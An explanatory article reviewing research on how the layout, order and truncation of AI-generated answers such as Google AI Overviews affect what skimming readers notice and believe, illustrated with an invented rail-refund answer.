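# How the presentation of AI answers shapes what skimming readers believe

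## From the text on the screen to the belief in the reader's mind

When a person asks an AI assistant a question, a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) writes a reply, and an app or web page displays it. Much of the research on these replies is about whether their sentences are true. Research on presentation examines what people believe after looking at a reply, often at only part of it.

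A reader can come away from an entirely true answer with a false belief if she never reached the sentence that mattered. A mistake near the end of an answer, on the other hand, may do no harm to someone who stopped reading after the second line. Which of these happens depends partly on what comes first, how much the screen shows, and the layout, meaning the answer's paragraphs, bullets, headings, bold type and length.

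What readers believe also depends on how they read. *ReTrace* (2025), a paper about a tool for displaying the long reasoning texts of AI models, uses a description of skimming from the reading researcher Rayner and colleagues, in which the eyes move quickly through a text to pick up its general idea. Skimmers read selectively and leave parts of the text unread. They do this to cope with the amount of text, and most of a long answer is irrelevant to most of the people who get it. Skimming also takes concentration, so it is not the same as carelessness.

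### Where people meet AI answers

Readers who use a chat app such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini have chosen to ask an AI, but readers who search Google may see an AI answer without having chosen to. Google's results page can show an AI-written summary called an AI Overview, usually above the links and partly hidden behind a "Show more" button. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion people a month.

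How often a reader sees an overview depends on how they phrase the search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from the United States in March and April 2026. They got an overview for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe AI search as a move from navigation, where people choose among sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer.

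Some AI text reaches people who haven't asked a question. Phones condense messages and news alerts into a line or two, and Google's Daily Brief summarizes a person's inbox, calendar and tasks each morning. Pichai describes it as "built for skimming". Voice differs from text because someone listening through a speaker or audio glasses cannot glance ahead for a qualification. They hear the sentences in order until the answer ends or they interrupt it.

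### A refund answer in which every sentence is true

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant, "Can I get a refund on this ticket?" The answer below and the rail company whose rules it describes are invented.

1. Yes, within 14 days of purchase.
2. The 14 days start on the day you paid, not on the day you travel.
3. You can make the request on the website, in the app or at a ticket office.
4. You will need the booking reference from your confirmation email.
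5. The money goes back to the card you paid with.
6. Most refunds arrive within five working days.
7. If you booked for several people, you can return one ticket and keep the others.
8. The refund does not cover non-flexible fares.
9. Your confirmation email shows your fare type under the price.
10. After 14 days, you can still change the date of a flexible ticket for a fee.

In the example, the opening "yes" is meant as the company's general rule, with the exception to follow, which is how many companies write their own terms. It may look like a cheat because it is the wrong answer for anyone with a non-flexible fare, but a fact-checker who checked each sentence separately against the company's terms would find nothing to correct.

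A traveller with a non-flexible ticket who stops after the first sentence of the answer will wrongly believe that she can get her money back if she asks within two weeks. If she read through the seventh sentence, she would still believe this, and would also know when the two weeks began, where to apply and when to expect the money. Those details would probably make the refund seem more certain. She would learn only in the eighth sentence that the refund is conditional, and only in the ninth how to check whether she meets the condition.

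A traveller with a flexible ticket who stops reading at the same point forms a true belief. Some skimmers jump ahead instead of stopping. Someone who reads only the first sentence and the last, which is the tenth, would see the word "flexible" there and might or might not wonder about it.

The eighth sentence is a qualification, meaning a condition, exception, negation or hedge that changes what a statement commits the speaker to. The text as a whole is answer-first, meaning that the conclusion comes before the reasons, conditions and caveats. This order serves the traveller with the flexible ticket very well.

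### The steps between text and belief

The model first generates the text, and it can make errors or leave out the exclusion. Even a careful reader can't learn of a missing warning from the answer alone. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, cites an earlier audit of baby-care and pregnancy questions in which the vast majority of overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

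The interface then displays some of what the model generated. Truncation means showing only part of a text, by cutting it, folding it behind a button or shortening it for a small display. Google truncates long overviews by default, so the crawler (a program that loads web pages automatically) that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery built had to click "Show more" to collect the full text. A user who does not click sees less than the auditors did. If the interface hides everything after the third sentence of the refund answer, the traveller can read every visible word carefully and still be wrong about her ticket.

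Readers look at only some of what the interface displays, and they tend to favour the beginning. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports this from gaze recordings of people reading model responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) finds that even annotators, whose task is to compare AI responses, often decide before they have finished reading them. At this stage, the refund answer goes wrong for the traveller who stops early. Stopping early can also keep a reader from seeing a false sentence. If refunds from this company really take ten working days, the sixth sentence is false, but a person who stopped after the first never picks up the wrong figure.

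A reader can look at a sentence without understanding it. The traveller may read that the refund does not cover non-flexible fares, check her email, find that her fare type is "Saver", and not know that a Saver ticket is non-flexible. Researchers use the word "uptake" for whether a reader can recognise or recall information after reading it. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising information from comprehending it, and both from applying it in a later decision. The traveller recognises the rule about non-flexible fares but does not comprehend what it means for her ticket.

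The reader also has to accept what she has understood. Reliance means adopting the AI's answer as one's own. Over-reliance is adopting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. For example, a traveller with a flexible ticket might reject a correct answer that she can get a refund because the company refused her one last year. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) scores people separately on whether they follow good advice and whether they keep to their own judgement when the advice is bad, and counts reliance as appropriate only when both scores are high.

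The refund answer is hard to classify under this scheme. The full advice was good, but the traveller who stopped early relied on only part of it. It isn't clear whether that was over-reliance on the AI or a failure to take in what the AI had written. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more broadly, as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities. That doesn't resolve the question either, because the model was capable of stating the rule.

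*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures the calibration gap, which is the difference between readers' confidence in an AI answer and the probability the model assigns to that answer. A small gap would not protect the traveller either. The model can assign a high probability to a correct account of the policy, and she can be just as confident in that account but still be mistaken about her own ticket.

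Finally, she may act on her belief. If her plans change and she buys a seat on an earlier train, wrongly expecting a refund for the first one, she loses the price of a ticket. She could check first, but people rarely click the sources an overview cites. In a month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. Some of them may have checked in other ways, such as through the ordinary links further down.

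### Truthfulness of the text and truthfulness of the belief

Text-level truthfulness is the share of statements in the generated text that are true or supported. Belief-level truthfulness is how accurate readers' beliefs about the question are after they see the answer.

The audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery is a good example of text-level measurement. They used a language model to break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 small factual claims, rewrote each claim so that it made sense by itself, and checked it against the pages the overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and for the remaining 7.0% the auditors found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve. Claims in that last group may still be true. For example, one was that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, which no cited page mentioned.

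A procedure like this would check the refund answer's 14-day rule and its exclusion of non-flexible fares as separate items, and would presumably pass both. It would ignore which came first and whether readers had to click a button to see one of them. A missing caveat would not lower the score either, because the procedure checks only claims that the model wrote. The audit set out to test whether overviews are faithful to their sources, so none of this is a mistake in it.

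Belief-level truthfulness depends on who reads an answer as well as on what it says. To measure it for the refund answer, someone would have to show the answer to travellers, ask each of them whether her own ticket qualifies, and compare the replies with the fares they hold. The same wording will score well if most of the company's customers buy flexible tickets, but may score badly if most buy cheap ones. Some of the accuracy will also come from what people knew before they read the answer. The measure is therefore more expensive and less stable than an audit, and a developer cannot compute it from the text alone, but it is much closer to what the traveller cares about.

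### What different studies measure

Audits of text cover the start of the chain. Researchers have studied the later steps with eye tracking, field data and randomized experiments. Their results are easy to mix up because the same phrase, "AI summaries influence users", can describe a change in attention, trust, attitude or factual belief, and a study that measures one of these has not measured the others. The traveller could look at the eighth sentence, rate the answer as trustworthy, come away with a favourable opinion of the company's refund policy, and still be wrong about her own ticket.

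In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 people looked on simulated Google pages with an AI Overview at the top. Eye tracking measures attention, so it can show that a person looked at a line of text, but not that she understood or believed it.

Field data have the advantage of coming from real searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized field experiment. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery summarise its result as a 38% drop in clicks on ordinary results when overviews appear, with no improvement in users' reported satisfaction. But clicks are a poor measure even of attention. Edmonds (2026), in *AllSERP*, analysed 2,776 recorded search trials and found that people looked at 99.7% of the advertising carousels at the top of the page, while only 10% of clicks landed there. A reader who doesn't click on a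 source may therefore have ignored it, noticed it and felt reassured, or already had what she needed.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Aral and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment they ran, reference links made people trust AI search results more even when the links were wrong.

Attitudes are evaluations, such as whether a person favours or opposes something, so they can't be marked right or wrong. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and some had none. The pages were assigned at random, so differences in responses could be attributed to the summaries. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable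 by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest but clear effect, but had no detectable effect on support for related policies. Summaries that stressed harms shifted both. Since attitudes and policy support can respond differently within one experiment, it seems unwise to treat either as evidence about factual belief, which the experiment did not test.

Researchers can test factual belief, and asking people how sure they feel is not an adequate substitute. Mei and colleagues note that self-reports such as confidence are easy to collect but may not match tested performance. They had 62 people write announcements and similar posts with the help of an AI model and then answer multiple-choice questions about what their final drafts stated. These questions tested uptake but not belief, because a person can know exactly what a text states and think it wrong. For the refund answer, researchers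 could test uptake by asking "Which fares does the refund not cover?" and belief by asking "Will you get your money back?"

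## How much of an AI answer people read, and which parts

About fifteen years ago, the psychologists Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne argued that skimmers satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. In their account, a skimmer starts a passage and keeps a rough sense of how much she is getting from it. She reads on while the gain stays above some threshold, and when it drops below, she jumps ahead or gives up on the text. She does this because she can't know where the useful parts are without reading some of the text first. Duggan and Payne tracked the eyes of people skimming under time pressure and found that they paid more attention to the beginnings of paragraphs, the tops of pages and the early pages of a document. This is what one would expect if skimmers start many passages and abandon a lot of them.

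The refund answer is badly arranged for a reader like this. Its first sentence is very useful to the traveller, but the next six are much less useful, since she probably doesn't care yet which card the money will go back to. The exclusion comes in the eighth sentence, and she could reasonably stop before then. She can only guess the value of the unread part from what she has read, and a qualification can be far more useful than the sentences just before it.

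The satisficing account doesn't predict how much of an AI answer people will read, because the threshold depends on the person and what they want to know. Researchers have to measure how much people read, and only a few have done so.

### How long people look at an AI Overview

Allawati and colleagues made the most careful measurements of how people read AI Overviews. In a Melbourne laboratory, 36 participants each did ten search tasks. For each task, they read a short scenario, such as wondering whether they give less to charity than the average American, and then clicked a link that ran a ready-made query. The simulated page showed an overview above ten ordinary results. Participants could open the results and had no time limit. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, the short pauses during which the eye takes in what it is looking at.

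On average, participants fixated on the overview for 27.3 seconds per page and on all ten results together for 14.8 seconds, even though the results contained 2.8 times as many words. They fixated for 170 milliseconds per word on the overview, 99.5 on the first result, and between 36 and 70 on each of the other nine. The gap between the overview and the results was widest in tasks that only required finding a fact. In tasks that required some understanding of a subject, it was smaller and not statistically significant.

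Allawati and colleagues suspect that their participants looked at the overview partly because it interested them, and not only because it was at the top. They mention an older experiment in which people looked more at the first ordinary result than at the adverts above it.

We can roughly estimate how much of the overview people read in 27 seconds, although Allawati and colleagues did not work this out. Adults usually read English prose silently at about 240 words a minute, or 250 milliseconds per word. Dividing 27.3 seconds by 170 milliseconds suggests that the overviews had about 160 words, which would take 40 seconds to read at that speed. The participants spent about two-thirds of that time on them, or about three-quarters including the 3.2 seconds in which their eyes were moving between fixations. If they read at a normal speed whenever they were reading, they skipped between a quarter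 and a third of the text.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people who rated pairs of short AI responses, averaging about 58 words, and chose the better one in each pair. They made 0.78 fixations per word, and their first fixation on a word lasted about 340 milliseconds. Multiplying the two gives roughly 265 milliseconds per word, so Allawati's participants spent about 64% as long on each word as these raters, who had a reason to read everything.

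However, the number of unfixated words in an answer does not show how many were skipped, because people can read a word without fixating on it. They normally pass over many short words, such as "of" and "the", because they can make them out from the corner of the eye or guess them from the context. The readers in the OASST-ETC experiment all had at least a master's degree, and they still did not fixate on about half of the words. That is more than one would expect from careful reading, so they were probably skimming some of the text.

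My estimate for the overviews also doesn't reveal which words people missed.

Allawati and colleagues divided the total time by the number of words in the overview and did not match fixations to individual words, so their figures don't show which words participants read. A participant could have produced the average figure by reading the first 110 words carefully and then stopping, by reading the first 55 words twice, or by reading scattered words all the way to the end. The difference matters for the refund answer, which has about 110 words, with the exclusion starting at about the 80th. A traveller who read the first two-thirds and stopped would miss the exclusion, but one who skimmed evenly to the end would have a fair chance of catching it.

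Reading time also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 107 milliseconds per word. A participant one standard deviation below the average spent about 63 milliseconds per word, a quarter of the normal reading time, while a participant one standard deviation above it had enough time to read everything.

All participants had university degrees, and about three-quarters were under 29. They could not change the query, and the researchers left out health and politics. They were sitting in a laboratory with nothing else to do, so people at home may well spend less time on an overview.

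### Which parts get the attention

Allawati's participants spent about four times as long looking at the part of the page visible without scrolling as at everything below it (340 seconds versus 82 over the ten tasks). That part made up only 44% of the page on average, so it got more than five times as much viewing time per unit of area. Individual fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts, so people who scrolled down seem to have looked at things in much the same way as before, but at far fewer of them.

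This result is about the whole page. The overview took up only about a quarter of the area it shared with the ordinary results, so most of it was probably above the fold. The fold figures can't show whether people neglected the end of the overview.

Chat answers provide better evidence on that. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, talked to AI models about topics they picked from a list. They asked at least three questions per topic and either scored one answer at a time or compared two side by side. The study used webcams to estimate, about ten times a second, where on the text the workers were looking.

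The workers looked more at the beginning of an answer, but not always at its very first words. When two answers appeared side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer. On the left-hand one, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. An answer's position on the screen can therefore change which of its words people look at most.

The length of an answer affected which parts readers focused on. They reached the end of a short answer quickly, then went back over what they had read, and gave a large share of their attention to the last part. In long answers, they moved on slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. A qualification at the end therefore seems fairly likely to be noticed in a short answer but is much easier to miss in a long one.

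Some readers read steadily to the end, some read partway and then went back over what they had already seen, and some barely read the answer at all. Individual gaze paths often jumped back and forth and looked little like the smooth average.

Readers also tended to get further in answers they preferred. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to finish answers they like, which fits the satisficing account. But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that their readers spent slightly more time per word on responses that earlier raters had rejected, so longer reading time doesn't always mean approval. Those responses may have been harder to follow.

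The webcam data probably understate how much people skim. The researchers checked how much of each answer 83 workers had viewed and how much of their recorded gaze fell on the answers. Thirty-nine fell below one of the thresholds. The researchers then reviewed the workers' required summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or vague, along with 9.4% of the tasks.

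Excluding these participants makes sense in a study of preferences, because someone who hasn't read two answers can't judge well which is better. But it also removes some of the people who read least, which is a problem when measuring reading habits. Some of those excluded may have had poor webcams or only wanted the money, so including them all would not give an accurate result either.

The job also encouraged reading, because workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before they could ask the next question. 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the averages mostly describe a small group of practised workers.

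### Pressing "Show more" without reading to the end

Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* reports that 88% of participants clicked "Show more" on truncated overviews, but the median scroll depth was only 30% of the overview's height. A reader can expand an overview, glance at it and decide she has seen enough. The people who coded the recordings judged that 86% of participants had skimmed quickly.

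Growth Memo is Kevin Indig's newsletter about search marketing. Indig designed the study with Eric van Buskirk, who ran it in March and April 2025. Participants talked aloud while doing eight live Google searches on their own phones or computers, six of which brought up an AI overview. The study's sponsors were two companies that help businesses become more visible in search results and AI answers, which gives them a commercial interest in where readers look.

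The reporting is also careless in places. The headline gives 70 participants, but the method section gives 69 (42 on phones and 27 on desktop computers). The summary mentions about 400 encounters with overviews, but the method section counts about 350 valid observations. Each person did several searches, so the sample is 69 people, not 350 independent cases.

A bigger problem is that the average scroll depth Growth Memo gives, 75%, can't be right if the median is 30%. At least half of the observations must be at 30% or lower, so even if all the others were at 100%, the mean would be at most 65%. Growth Memo says that a few outliers skew the average, but a few outliers can't raise it that much on a scale that ends at 100%.

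Its other figures suggest a much lower mean. Average depth ranged from 34% for promo codes to 54% for a how-to question. By device, it was 54% on phones and 29% on desktops. Weighting the device figures by the number of participants gives an overall mean of about 44%, which is compatible with a median of 30%.

People scrolled further for a health question (52%) than for promo codes, which fits Growth Memo's explanation that people go deeper when more is at stake. But they scrolled furthest for how to waterproof fabric boots, where little can go wrong, perhaps because they wanted to see all the steps. With only one or two searches of each kind, it is hard to know why the depths differed.

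Scroll depth is a poor measure of reading. Someone who never scrolls inside the overview scores 0%, but she may have read everything visible without scrolling. Desktop screens usually show more text at once, which could be why desktop users scrolled less. Someone who flicks to the bottom of an overview on her phone scores 100% without having read it.

The time people spent is probably more informative. Growth Memo gives the average time per overview as 31 seconds in one passage and 30 to 45 seconds in another. The 31-second figure is close to the 27 seconds in Allawati's laboratory, despite the very different methods. It may be a little high, because talking aloud slows people down and the coders logged only parts of the page that held attention for about five seconds or more. Half a minute is enough to read about 120 words at a normal speed, which would cover the whole refund answer but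 only part of a long overview.

### Whether readers go on to the sources

A reader who skips part of an overview could still find what they missed, or notice a mistake, by opening one of the websites linked on the page. The field experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides the best evidence on how often overviews stop people from doing this. The researchers recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change over the two weeks or weren't sure.

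The researchers revised their results in June 2026, and PPC Land, a trade news site about online advertising, reported the new figures. In searches that would normally produce an overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.62 times per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 times when they could see it, a drop of 39.8%, slightly more than in the April draft. The share of searches without any outside click rose from 54% with the overview hidden to 73% with it visible, so in nearly one in five of these searches, someone who would otherwise have opened another website did not. As expected, the two groups behaved alike in searches that did not trigger an overview, since the extension had nothing to remove there.

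People in the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the sites they opened and were about equally likely to go straight back to Google, so the lost visits seem to have been ordinary ones. The loss would matter less if those visits had been ones where people opened a page and immediately left.

The drop in clicks came entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page, which made up more than 80% of searches with an overview. When the overview appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. Position also seems to matter for attitudes, but Google decides where to put each overview, and Agarwal and Sen point out that the lower ones may appear in different kinds of search.

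The Pew Research Center (2025), a polling and research organisation, studied browsing data from American adults who shared their online activity with it. In March 2025, 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

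Google has a point about the queries, because questions with simple answers may be both more likely to produce an overview and less likely to need a click. The difference between 8% and 15% therefore doesn't prove that overviews reduce clicks. But Agarwal and Sen hid overviews at random and still found that overviews reduced clicks by nearly as much in relative terms, so the kind of query can't be the main explanation.

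The two sources differ much more on how common clicking is. In the experiment, 27% of searches with a visible overview led to at least one outside click, compared with 8% in Pew's study. The experiment accepted only people who actively browsed on desktop Chrome, and it counted unique searches, whereas Pew counted visits to search pages. These differences could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

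Clicks on the sources cited inside an overview are even rarer, at about 1% in Pew's data. Agarwal and Sen write in a summary of their experiment that these citations accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks to outside sites from searches with an overview, that is about three clicks per hundred such searches.

Growth Memo found much higher rates, with 7.4% of desktop users and 19% of phone users clicking a citation or link icon in the overview. Some of those clicks may only have opened a list of sources. People who know they are being recorded probably also explore more than usual, in which case both these click rates and the 88% who pressed "Show more" are likely too high for everyday searches.

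Readers can do some checking without clicking. Eight of the 33 people who answered written questions for Allawati and colleagues mentioned a need to check AI summaries, and some said they compared them with the ordinary results. A result's title and two-line extract may be enough to confirm a date or a price, but they are less likely to contain an exception. An extract from the rail company's website could easily repeat the 14-day rule and leave out the exception for non-flexible fares, which would make the traveller more confident in her mistake. Readers also give ordinary results less attention than they used to. The first result received 9% of the looking time in Allawati's experiment, compared with 31% in an earlier experiment by other researchers in which the page had only links.

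People who use a chat interface may depend on the answer even more. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. According to PPC Land, those who stayed with it clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, so the AI Mode figure is, if anything, too high. But many people left this group or found a way around AI Mode, so the figure describes only those who were willing to keep using it.

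## What changes when the answer comes first

An AI answer can come first in three ways. Google can put it at the top of the results page, above the links. The answer can open with its conclusion, before the reasons and conditions, as the refund answer does. And a reader can see the answer before forming a view of her own.

An answer can come first on the page, first within the reply, or before the reader has formed a view, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An overview at the top of the page may spend two sentences on background before it reaches a conclusion. A traveller who read the company's terms when she booked already has a view about refunds before she sees the reply, even if it is at the top of the page and opens with the answer. Most experiments with AI summaries varied only the position on the page, so their results may not apply to the order of sentences.

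### Primacy and anchoring

Psychologists have two main names for the extra influence of early information. Primacy is the tendency to remember what came first and give it more weight. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing a stranger. Those who heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" formed a better impression than those who heard the same words in reverse. Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial figure or judgement and adjust too little from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

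Early information doesn't always have the most influence. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) sets out competing theories of memory. People may store the first items more firmly and rehearse them more, with nothing earlier to interfere, but the most recent items are often the easiest to retrieve. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that some experiments find earlier information has more influence (primacy) and others find later information does (recency), and that it isn't clear which conditions produce each. An ideal reasoner would show neither effect, because the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

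The traveller who reads only "Yes, within 14 days of purchase" believes it because she has seen nothing else, so explaining her belief doesn't require primacy or anchoring. Those theories matter for someone who reads to the end. She has all the information, so order can affect her only through what she remembers, how she interprets the later sentences, or how far she is willing to revise her first impression. Experiments in which everyone reads the full text measure only the effect on readers who finish, which could be tiny even if the effect on those who stop early is large.

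### The summary's place on the page

The experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which AI summaries shifted attitudes on health issues, also varied where the summary appeared. Each participant saw a page of twelve results, in random order, on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. An OpenAI model wrote each summary from the same results, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore repeated one side of the debate without adding new information.

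Participants then rated the subject on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged. People who saw no summary gave an average rating of 3.43. The other averages were:

| Summary stressed | At the top | In the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3.89 | 3.74 |
| Harms | 2.92 | 3.17 |

The harm summaries lowered attitudes by 0.27 standard deviations, about as much as the benefit summaries raised them. Moving the summary from the middle to the top had a much smaller effect than including a summary at all. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation in attitudes that a factor accounts for, was 0.004 for the summary's position and 0.052 for its presence.

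The position effect was statistically significant for harm summaries but not for benefit summaries. However, the two effects did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = .46), so the results don't establish that position matters only for harm summaries. The data are compatible with a small position effect for both.

Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do, such as drink raw milk, or on their support for related policies. Seeing a summary affected intentions much as it affected policy support, with a significant effect only for harm summaries. The null results for position are fairly weak evidence that position doesn't matter, because the researchers chose groups large enough to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations, and the differences in intentions were only about half that.

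Something like anchoring probably contributed to the position effect, which seems too large to be explained only by more people reading a summary at the top. About 78% of participants with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, against 73% of those with one in the middle. If a summary affected only those who read it, it moved each of them by about half a point, so four or five extra readers per hundred would shift the average by only about 0.02. The observed differences were 0.15 and 0.25. However, self-reports of reading are unreliable, and people may also have read the top summary more carefully.

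The attitude score also doesn't distinguish shifts towards the truth from shifts away from it. Someone who warmed to fluoridation because it reduces tooth decay, a well-supported claim, counts the same as someone who warmed to raw milk because it supposedly helps lactose-intolerant people, which is false.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of order when they controlled what people saw and when. They asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Everyone began with the seller's description. Half then saw Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited the summaries by hand to make a positive and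 a negative version of each.

The regression estimates imply that a summary moved attitudes towards its view by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, shifting ratings by about 1.5 points when they came first, compared with 0.3. Some of that gap may exist because people had just read a seller's description, so they were already fairly positive and had less room to move up.

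So the summary strongly anchored people's ratings only until they read something else. That offers little reassurance about AI Overviews, because people who see one rarely click through to a source. Wang and colleagues make the same point about Google and Amazon, which both show the summary first. Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

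Differences in set-up may explain why order mattered so much more here than in the health experiment. Wang's participants saw one source at a time and had to rate it before seeing the next, while Xu's participants could see the whole page and start wherever they liked. A desktop results page is more like Xu's set-up. On a phone, where an overview can fill the screen, the reader's experience may be closer to that of Wang's participants, although she doesn't have to rate the overview before scrolling.

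Other research on order is harder to interpret. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) followed people through several searches on a debated topic and found that most of the change in their attitudes came at the first query. The paper suggests primacy as a cause, but also mentions that people may have met new information at that point or thought the study expected them to change their minds. In *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), people received a search results page and an AI-generated podcast in different orders, and the order effects varied with the viewpoint the material favoured.

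### The conclusion's place within the answer

A clean test of answer-first writing would move the conclusion of an AI answer, keep its sentences the same, and measure what readers believe. No published experiment seems to have done this. Researchers have tried withholding the direct answer, but that changes how much information readers get as well as its order.

The closest direct test is *Why Would You Suggest That?* by Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), who asked 99 people to imagine that they were news reporters choosing a headline with the help of AI. Some responses suggested a headline and then explained it, while others gave the reasoning first. Participants rated whether each response made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. None of the ratings differed significantly between types of response.

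Participants also ranked responses side by side, with mixed results. When the model had no examples of the user's earlier writing, the rankings showed no significant difference between explaining before the answer and explaining after it (p = .53). Another set of rankings, which focused on where the explanation came, did show significant differences, and the researchers report that people trusted the answer more when the explanation followed it. They write that this held with and without the user's earlier writing, which seems to conflict with the lack of a significant difference in the first rankings.

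Even a clear result would be weak evidence about skimming, because a news headline has no correct answer and participants couldn't end up with a true or false belief about it. The researchers also used a different prompt to produce each order, and a model that explains itself first may suggest a different headline. People normally see one response at a time when they use an assistant, so the ratings, which showed no effect, are probably better evidence about everyday trust.

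Older experiments on newspaper headlines offer indirect evidence, since a headline precedes an article much as an opening sentence precedes the rest of an answer. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, studied headlines that were misleading but not plainly false. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students read invented stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters, in which the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially over the long term. Some saw a headline about the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and others saw one like "Number of Burglaries Going Up". On a quiz about the articles, the first group got 58% right and the second 46%.

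Every sentence these students read was consistent with the story, and they had the whole article, so order and emphasis affected what they remembered even when they read on. However, *How headlines sometimes matter* (Lumley, 2014) quotes a New Yorker article reporting that readers of the factual articles still made sound inferences, apparently because they noticed the mismatch and allowed for it. With opinion articles, memory was unaffected, but people who read a headline suggesting that genetically modified food is dangerous predicted much higher public-health costs than the evidence warranted.

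Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations: a headline leads readers to favour one interpretation of the text, and readers then struggle to update their memory when the text doesn't fit that interpretation. The sample was small, though, and the memory effect doesn't always replicate.

*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* is more useful for skimming because some participants saw only the headline. In its first experiment, 629 American adults saw an accurate, a questioning or an exaggerated headline about white wine and skin cancer, either alone or above the full article. They then answered three questions testing whether they recognised facts from the article. With an accurate headline, people who had the article got 0.73 more answers right than those who had only the headline. The gain was 0.67 with a questioning headline and 0.01 with the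 exaggerated one, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer".

The researchers' conclusion that correct information in the article probably can't undo the damage of an exaggerated headline seems too strong. When a second set of questions asked people to apply the facts to a new case, reading the article helped whichever headline they had seen. The exaggerated headline may also have helped people guess the answers to the recognition questions, which could explain why reading the article didn't raise their scores. Average recognition scores did not differ significantly between the three types of headline, which suggests that among people who saw only a headline, those who saw the exaggerated one did better than the rest. But among people who had the whole article, those with an accurate headline still recognised the most facts.

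Research on corrections suggests that order matters less when the text openly deals with the conflict. Fact-checkers must choose whether to begin with the false claim or the truth. A popular recommendation is the "truth sandwich", which states the fact, then the false claim, then the fact again. In four experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrections that began with the myth to those that began with the fact, though they didn't test the full sandwich.

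In the first experiment, 588 Americans read corrections of myths about climate change. Their general beliefs were about the same whether the fact or the myth came first. The order made a clear difference on only one question, which asked how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read the fact first answered 89% on average, and people who read the myth first answered 77%. In the second experiment, 1,002 students on an online course learned roughly equally well from lectures in either order.

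The last two experiments covered subjects such as alcohol, hypnotism and flu. When 99 people took a test immediately, it made no significant difference whether the myth or the fact came first. When 197 students took the test one or three weeks later, corrections that began with the myth worked somewhat better, which fits recency more than primacy. In both experiments, corrections in either order worked much better than no correction.

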